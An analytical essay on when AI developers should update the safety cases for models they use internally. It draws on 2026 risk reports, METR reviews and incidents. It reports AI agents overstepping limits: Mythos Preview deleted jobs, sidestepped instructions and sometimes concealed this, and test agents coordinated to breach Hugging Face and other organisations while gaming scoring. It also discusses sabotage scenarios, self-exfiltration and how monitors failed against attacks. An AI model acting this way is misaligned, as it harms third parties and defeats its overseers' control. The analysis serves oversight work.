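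None of these laws requires a developer to tell a regulator within a fixed number of days that a change in internal use has invalidated its safety case, and neither does Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's framework. Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a model takes on a new privileged task, which none of these documents requires either. A regulator or legislature could fill much of this gap by extending the EU's wording to internal models and adding a fixed deadline that starts when New York's "reasonable belief" test is met.

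## What happened in 2026 when internal models outgrew their last assessment?

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk assessment centred on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable released model. That same month, its staff started using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the company took six weeks to publish an assessment of it. Both documents are public, so they are a good test of the rule that Delaney and colleagues propose. Over the summer, incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic tested another part of the rule, which covers new evidence that undermines a safety case even though the model hasn't changed.

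### Thirteen claims about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the policy that took effect on February 24. The same day, Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. The report covers all Anthropic models, including internal ones, but focuses on Opus 4.6 as "our most capable model". If Anthropic published the report together with the policy, that description was out of date almost at once.

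Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low but not negligible". It listed 13 claims behind this conclusion, with examples of what would undermine each one. The table compares five of these claims with what Anthropic later reported about Mythos Preview.

| Claim in February | Example of what would undermine it | Later report on Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress is gradual. | A new model has gains worth a fivefold increase in computing power. | The gap from Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between earlier releases. |
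| No new capability casts doubt on the alignment audit. | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress. | The model was "significantly more capable" than any before it. |
| Every widely used model has had an alignment audit. | A newly trained model goes into broad use, even internally. | A 24-hour review came before internal use, and a fuller assessment came later. |
| The audit finds dangerous tendencies. | A model that passed an audit attempts something unexpected and egregiously misaligned. | The most worrying early behaviour appeared in internal use, not in the tests. |
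| The safeguards still work against the model. | The model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of completing a secret side task unnoticed. | Success rose from about 0% to 3.8% in runs with long written reasoning. |

The second claim probably failed, because three months of progress is a low threshold and Anthropic describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores in the model's system card. The first may have failed too, depending on how the gains compare with a fivefold increase in computing power. The fourth is a matter of judgement, because the behaviour was reckless but perhaps not egregious. The safeguards claim held, based on the figures in the table.

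Under the proposed rule, the model's means had clearly increased, and the February report had named the assumptions now in doubt. Some of the earlier evidence also couldn't be applied to Mythos Preview. METR (2026) agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used that model for weeks without major incidents, and Mythos Preview had no record of public use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report's claims about automated research don't apply to Mythos Preview.

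### How the argument changed in April

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on April 7, 2026, rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The argument changed more than the rating did. In February, Anthropic had relied partly on limits to Opus 4.6's abilities, such as its inability to sustain work on long software tasks. By April, it thought Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every step of the sabotage scenarios if nobody monitored it and it could retry after failures, so it stopped relying on most such limits. The main exceptions were limits on how reliably the model could act and how well it could hide what it was doing.

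The other arguments also weakened. For each scenario, Anthropic rates how much protection comes from the model's lack of inclination to cause harm and how much from monitoring.

| Scenario | Lack of inclination, February to April | Monitoring, February to April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent, deliberately poor work on safety research | Strong to moderate | Weak, unchanged |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate, unchanged | Moderate, unchanged |
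| Hidden weaknesses in code | Moderate, unchanged | Moderate, unchanged |
| Poisoned training data for later models | Strong to moderate | Moderate to weak |
| Copying itself out of the company | Moderate, unchanged | Moderate to weak |
| A lasting rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate to weak | Weak, unchanged |

Five of the twelve ratings in the table fell and none rose. Anthropic raised one rating outside the table, now counting its staff's habit of checking the model's work as moderate protection in the first scenario. In February it had counted a similar factor as weak protection.

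The ratings fell even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and had also improved its monitoring. In February, its automatic monitor checked a sample of at least 10% of most users' prompts to the company's coding agent. By April, monitors covered most prompts from the most common agent tools. The ratings were lower because greater capability weakened the evidence on motive and opportunity.

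Both overall ratings include the words "very low", but they are hard to compare because Anthropic changed what it was rating. The February rating covers catastrophic outcomes and includes innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April rating covers "significantly harmful outcomes" and excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic also left out two scenarios, sabotage at other AI developers and inside governments, because the model wasn't on general sale.

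The update also has no equivalent of the February list of 13 claims. Instead, Anthropic warns in a short paragraph that many findings could make the assessment inapplicable to a future model, and says it is "likely to redo" the analysis for training runs that could change the overall risk. The February list included numbers, such as the fivefold increase and the 60% score. Without them, outsiders have much less information for judging whether the next model has outgrown the April assessment.

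### What Anthropic learned while staff used the model

Anthropic later admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally. In early use, the model sometimes ignored instructions to get around technical obstacles. It twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic saw it being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million of its outputs.

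The company found no evidence of a hidden goal behind this behaviour. It added training to discourage the behaviour, so the model changed during the six weeks. The evidence on the model's motives therefore worsened after the model was in use, then partly improved. A safety case that Anthropic finished on February 24 would not have covered either change.

### Forty-two days instead of fourteen

If the count starts on February 24, the proposed rule would have required a comprehensive update by March 10. Anthropic published its update on April 7, 42 days after internal use began and 28 days after that deadline. It announced the model publicly the same day, which suggests that the company timed the update to the launch.

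A regulator may have learned of the new assessment before the public did. California's summaries are confidential, so Anthropic could have sent one in early March without it appearing in the public record.

The starting date is also debatable. Under the February report, small-scale use of a new model before its assessment is complete doesn't seriously undermine the conclusions, as long as someone oversees or monitors any actions with real-world effects. Anthropic refers to a period of "pilot" internal use, so it could argue that the 14-day deadline should run from the start of broad use. But the April update would have met that deadline only if broad use began on March 24 or later.

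An update on March 10 would have been less complete. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring took three weeks, which by itself was longer than the 14 days. Anthropic was also still changing its monitor. In a test on ten types of moderately sophisticated attack, the version from the early weeks of internal use largely stopped five, while the later version stopped the equivalent of seven and a half. The tester's best attack got past both versions almost every time.

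But the information mattered most in the early weeks, because staff were using the new model under the weaker monitor. A regulator would have learned more about the risk at that time from a first version in March, with a list of unfinished tests, than from a thorough report in April.

### A training error that reached back to Opus 4.6

The April update also described one of the accidents in which Anthropic had trained models on their written reasoning. In about 8% of the training episodes in which Mythos Preview learned from rewards, the software that scored the model could read this reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the model's reasoning, but says the same error affected the training of Opus 4.6.

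Opus 4.6 hadn't changed since February, but there was now a reason to trust the evidence of its limited ability to reason without showing it a little less. The February argument depended partly on that limitation. None of the 13 claims on the list covers a mistake in the training of Opus 4.6 itself, so checking them would not have directly revealed the problem.

The proposed rule might not have applied to the error either, because it doesn't clearly cover discoveries about an unchanged model. If it did, Anthropic would have had to issue a targeted update on the model's covert abilities within 14 days of finding the error. Disclosing the error in the update on a different model was reasonable, but someone who read only the February report would still be overconfident about Opus 4.6.

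### OpenAI pauses and restores a long-horizon model

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused the internal deployment of a long-horizon model (one that works on a task for a long time without human steering) after incidents, then restored it with more monitoring. OpenAI paused the deployment because of new evidence rather than because the model was new.

The incidents are relevant to motive because they show how the model behaves when it has time and freedom to act. They are also relevant to opportunity. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring, so the failed assumption was probably that the existing monitoring was enough. If a safety case had included this assumption, the first significant unforeseen incident would have contradicted it, and an update would have been due 14 days later.

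That deadline is less useful during a pause, when nobody can run the model and the important decision is whether to switch it back on. The proposed rule may require nothing at that point, because the developer could argue that extra monitoring has returned every risk factor to the level in its previous report. But that report had underestimated the risk, or the company wouldn't have needed to pause.

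It would make more sense for the developer to finish the new safety case before restoring the model. The 14-day deadline would then matter mainly for companies that keep using a model after an incident. Developers would also have a reason to pause use, since they could take longer over the new case without putting anyone at risk in the meantime.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out and moved to contain them. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

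The assumption that the agents were isolated failed. They had far more opportunity to cause harm than the test should have allowed, and by working together they showed greater means than a test of one agent would reveal. The evidence on motive is less clear. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. A model can evidently do serious damage in pursuit of a good score without any hostile long-term goal, so a safety case that covered only such goals would have missed this risk.

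The incident was plainly significant and presumably unforeseen. If the count starts when OpenAI had good reason to believe its agents were responsible, a new safety case was due by August 3. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It published a technical report on the incident on August 26, the same day as METR. The report came 37 days after OpenAI had identified its agents and 23 days after the deadline.

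As with Mythos Preview, OpenAI may have told regulators sooner in private. It was right to contain the agents and pause some training before publishing its full account. But even an excellent account of the breach would not replace a new argument that OpenAI could safely keep using its models.

The breach also matters for other developers' safety cases. In its February and April assessments, Anthropic argued that a harmful plan couldn't easily spread among its agents, because a person would probably come across it if it reached hundreds of copies of the model within a few days. This argument isn't among the 13 claims in the February list, so nothing in that list would have prompted a review when OpenAI's agents coordinated on a similar scale.

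Anthropic's argument applies to monitored internal use, and OpenAI's agents were being tested, so the breach doesn't refute it. But Anthropic wrote in April that its main monitoring system didn't cover most evaluations. If Anthropic had treated METR's findings as a reason to re-examine its own case, the rule's 14-day period would have ended on September 9.

### Why Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low"

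A change in a one-word rating doesn't always mean that the risk has changed, so it is an unreliable trigger for updating a report. The executive summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 first gave the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the document.

In July, the system card for Claude Opus 5 still described the misalignment risk as "very low". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the Risk Report it published on August 14. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also described the risk as "low". That rating therefore seems to reflect a judgement the company had already made rather than a discovery about Opus 5.5.

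These incidents presumably include those Anthropic disclosed on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Opportunity was again the risk factor that changed most, because the tests gave the models access to real targets.

This time, Anthropic had identified the weakness in its earlier assessment. In April, it wrote that its closed test environments might sometimes be misconfigured, and that a model as skilled as Mythos Preview could then escape. It considered such an escape somewhat unlikely, partly because it was using the model to look for these flaws.

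That creates a problem for the proposed rule, which requires a new safety case after a "significant and unforeseen" incident, because Anthropic could say that it had foreseen this one. Even if it had, the April rating did not fully allow for breaches of three organisations, or there would have been no need to raise it in August. A better test would be whether the incident is more serious or more frequent than the safety case assumed.

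An update was due by August 13, counting from the public disclosure on July 30, and the Risk Report came out a day later. But Anthropic must have known about the breaches before it disclosed them, so the real deadline was earlier. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic set out its misalignment argument more formally in the new report, which may help readers find the step that a later incident undermines.

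### What else the August report disclosed

The August report also disclosed a problem with an old safeguard. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that Anthropic uses against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic revised its risk rating retroactively after finding the gap. The opportunity for misuse already existed, so, as with the training error, an update was due within 14 days only if the proposed rule covers discoveries about existing risks.

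According to rud.is, the report kept its rating for automated research at "low", though with less confidence because the best tests no longer separate strong models. But the February report had rated the same risk "very low". A revision in between may explain the difference, since METR's review took into account expected changes to the February report. When a company revises a report after publication, the next one should specify which version it uses for comparison.

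Much of this information reached the public only through the periodic report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi called almost all of the periodic report's 186 pages meaningfully new. This is a good reason to keep the quarterly backstop, although outsiders may still wait months to learn about a change.

The report also disclosed another internal model. Axios reports that Anthropic calls it "Model 2", that it appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release it. The proposed rule would cover such a model from the start of its internal use, because it is more capable than any model on sale. If staff were already using it before July 31, a regulator should have had a safety case for it before the August report came out.

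## Who decides that a safety case no longer holds, and who can check?

Under the proposal by Delaney and colleagues, the developer decides whether a change has invalidated its safety case. If it decides that nothing important has changed, its regulator hears nothing until the next quarterly report. Some self-assessment is unavoidable, because only the developer's staff see every change as it happens. But they work for a company that usually benefits from concluding that the safety case still holds.

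### Why a developer might find no significant change

A comprehensive update can take weeks of testing, and it may lead a regulator to ask questions or managers to delay a project. The stakes can be much higher for a company about to go public, which has a strong reason to hope that its risks haven't changed. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, possibly in the largest share offering ever.

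This can affect the outcome even if nobody lies. Suppose the invented company must do a comprehensive update if a new model scores above a set level on a sabotage test. The test is noisy, and a model whose true score is just above the level has a 30% chance of scoring below it on any run. If the company runs the test three times and finds a reason to trust the lowest score, its chance of avoiding the update rises to about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The reason might sound sensible, such as a faulty grading script in the other two runs. The company could prevent this by deciding in advance how many runs count and recording all of them.

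A developer can also avoid the test, which leaves its risk estimate unchanged and gives it no increase to report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to disclose could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. A company that attacks its own monitoring every month will find more reasons to update its report, and will look worse than one that doesn't. A vague safety case also protects a company, because later findings can't clearly contradict it.

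Companies that do file have 14 days to finish the update, so they may be tempted to rush and resubmit the previous safety case with only the model name changed.

### Does a written record keep developers honest?

Despite these concerns, Charnock and colleagues think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" because reports, and the frameworks that California requires, leave a written record. If a safety claim turns out to be false or incomplete, regulators and others can confront the developer with what it wrote.

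Outside checking has already worked to some extent. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR could investigate Anthropic's claim because it was public and fairly specific, and in November METR partly disagreed with it.

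But a written record deters false statements better than it deters missing updates. If the company with the coding agent decides in February that a change doesn't matter, and nobody writes that down, there is no statement to check later. California's summaries are also confidential, so only the regulator can notice when one contradicts another. And a company can more easily claim SB 53's good-faith exception for misleading statements if it never ran the test that would have proved its statement wrong.

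SB 53's fines are too small to change this. Damage to the company's reputation is a stronger deterrent, but only if outsiders find out. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily confirm a report without access to the developer's models and infrastructure, and they call for stronger external oversight.

### Checking the argument without access

The review by Barrett and colleagues shows how much outsiders can find from published documents alone. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their only contact with the company was some clarification of the main claim before they started and a chance for it to comment on a draft near the end.

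The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for confidence that no credible remaining doubt could overturn the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. Together they then defined its scope, modelled the system and worked out how an internal AI model could cause severe harm. Two of them went through every step of the argument looking for defeaters (reasons it might fail), each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team then wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

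Apart from the vague terms, the main gap was in how well the test results applied to real use. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts on the tests of situational awareness. They also found no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed, and no worked examples supporting the premise that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm.

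Barrett and colleagues also criticised the case for not explaining what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They wanted this explanation because some of the abilities that would undermine the case, including situational awareness, also make a model more useful, so the developer is actively trying to create them.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had better evidence that it hadn't published, and they stress that the gaps reflect the state of the field. A review like this can show that an argument is weak as written, but not that the company recently changed its monitoring.

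### What METR found with access

METR has seen much more. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, when it worked from redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In each review, METR assesses an argument that Anthropic wrote.

METR's verdicts have varied. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from the company's models automating research was very low.

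Reviews can also improve a report. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3, and expected the public version to come to resemble the later one. It also expected Anthropic to revise the published section on automated research. It's unclear how many of these changes came from METR's comments, but a developer that knows an expert will read its argument has a reason to fix the weak parts before the review.

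The terms of a review affect how much the public can learn from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but when a company holds a veto, the public may see only the reviews it is willing to have published.

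METR had far better access when it checked Anthropic's claim about automated research. Over about 11 weeks, it examined internal test scores, staff surveys and data on training. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

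Two honest assessors could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the measurement is uncertain and they might count either all of the acceleration or only the part that AI caused. METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold of two. The same calculation with the ends of METR's range gives 1.24 and 2.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

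Readers can't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster too. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. McCandlish also promised a report on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

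METR published its finding 83 days after the August report came out. If Anthropic had been following the three-month backstop, its next full report would have been due nine days after that finding. Even a very good review may therefore arrive too late to correct a report before the next one replaces it.

### Comparing four companies at once

The *Frontier Risk Report* had an advantage over these reviews because METR assessed four companies itself instead of starting from one company's argument. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR stated that the companies had made no further redactions important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

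The finding about rogue deployments could serve as evidence against a company's safety case. But METR published the report in May, about two months after the assessment period ended. Participation was also voluntary, so a developer with a worse record could have declined.

A test similar to the attack on parts of Anthropic's systems in early 2026 took place at OpenAI in October. Employees of METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and METR's *Updates* records that they found a number of novel vulnerabilities. At both companies, outsiders found weaknesses within three weeks that the developer apparently hadn't known about. Safety cases that rely on monitoring should therefore allow for undiscovered flaws.

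### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team's role would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors.

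The terms of publication have improved. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly that a redaction is excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

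Not every evaluator gets these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the top level so far. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

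A month before the team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

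The October terms address part of this criticism, since a company that can't veto a finding has less control over its evaluator. METR also takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its record so far also counts in its favour, as it has twice criticised Anthropic's argument on automated research. But a new contract doesn't end friendships, and six people can't follow every change at a company whose models write most of its code. The published terms also include no power to stop a deployment or order an update.

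Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can publish its findings. Anthropic could later end METR's access, though doing so would attract attention.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be an attractive target, which is one reason to keep the embedded team's work separate from the rest of METR.

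### Who would notice an update that nobody filed?

A missing update is harder to find than a mistake in a published report. The table compares six ways to find missing updates.

| Remedy | Could it reveal the missing update? |
| --- | --- |
| Log of decisions not to update | Yes, if staff considered the change and someone outside the team reads the log |
| Sign-off by a named person | Not by itself |
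| Third-party compliance review | Yes, if the reviewer can see the company's own records of changes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, and probably soonest |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, if someone knows about both the change and the missing report |
| Regulator's power to reopen a case | Not by itself |

A log of staff decisions helps a reviewer catch changes that staff considered but wrongly dismissed. The reviewer can read their reasons and disagree, as inspectors do at US nuclear plants. But the log will have no entry for a change that nobody considered. The company should therefore also keep automatic records of new models, permissions and monitoring settings. A reviewer could then compare these records with the log and ask about any change that has no matching decision.

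Checking only a random sample of changes would miss many that should have led to an update. If a company makes 400 changes in a quarter and four of them should have led to an update, a reviewer who checks 40 at random has only about a one in three chance of including any of the four. It would be much better to check every new model, every wider permission and every weakened safeguard, plus a random sample of the rest. Even an imperfect audit may help, since Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees perform better when they expect to be audited.

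California's law doesn't directly require any third-party evaluation of this kind. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic and five other companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. A pledge to have an auditor also achieves little if the auditor checks only the reports the company filed.

Naming the person who signs off is mainly useful for making it harder to keep quiet about a change. If an executive had to certify each quarter that no unreported change had invalidated the safety case, concealing one would require a false statement. The written record that Charnock and colleagues rely on would then cover missing updates as well as misleading ones. The executive would also have a personal reason to ask staff what had changed. But naming someone doesn't itself uncover changes, and the Nimrod sign-off showed that a signature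 can be worthless if nobody has checked the work.

Employees are often the first to know that a safeguard has stopped working. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. An engineer who only sets an agent's permissions might not qualify. Failing to update a safety case would break the law only if the company had promised the update in its published framework. Summaries to the regulator are also confidential, so most employees wouldn't know what the company had filed. Developers could fix this by giving staff a list of reports, with the date and model version for each.

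Britain's offshore regulator can reopen a safety case, a power that none of the other remedies provides. SB 53 doesn't give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power over internal-use summaries. The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, but it may have no Model Report to reopen for a model that is only used internally. Even a regulator with the power to reopen a case would have no reason to intervene over an overdue report it didn't know about.

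Embedded evaluators could be allowed to tell the regulator that an update appears to be due, giving the date and type of change but no technical details. The company would have little to redact, and the regulator could then ask for those details.

Someone also has to use these powers. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

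### Can a developer write a good safety case about itself?

A person who sets out to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. This confirmation bias can affect even careful, honest people. It may be worse for an update, because the people writing it have already defended the conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues take the problem seriously but see it as a reason for external review, not for giving up safety cases. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they reviewed the case by trying to show that the system was not safe. A developer could similarly have staff who didn't write the case produce a counter-case before each comprehensive update. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that the reviewers could find the gaps only because Google DeepMind had published its argument. A company that made the same decision without a safety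 case would have the same biases, and outsiders would have less to criticise.

Time pressure is harder to answer. The external review took about four person-months for a single round of comments, without any new tests. Doing the same work in 14 days would take about eight people working full time, and some steps have to wait for others. Companies racing to release their next model are unlikely to spend months on a strong case for using the current one. Barrett and colleagues expect developers under commercial pressure to want a faster review, and leave open whether one is possible.

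Reviewers can start much of their work before the final test results arrive. A developer knows for weeks that a new model is coming, and reviewers can use that time to check the structure of the argument and its assumptions. Closer contact would also save time. Barrett and colleagues write that it would have let them reject the case quickly, on grounds they found very early, and ask for the missing information. Both measures assume that the developer wants an early rejection, but a company with a release date may not.

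Barrett and colleagues also raise a problem that more time and better reviewers wouldn't solve. Experience in other safety-critical industries suggests that testing the behaviour of a system nobody understands internally can't, by itself, provide enough assurance for a high-risk deployment, so they also want evidence about the company's processes and organisation. If they are right, some safety cases for internal AI use were inadequate when the company wrote them, before anything changed, as METR thought the February argument on automated research was. A rule about *invalidation* doesn't obviously cover such cases, so a credible outside finding that the argument never worked should also oblige the developer to write a new one.
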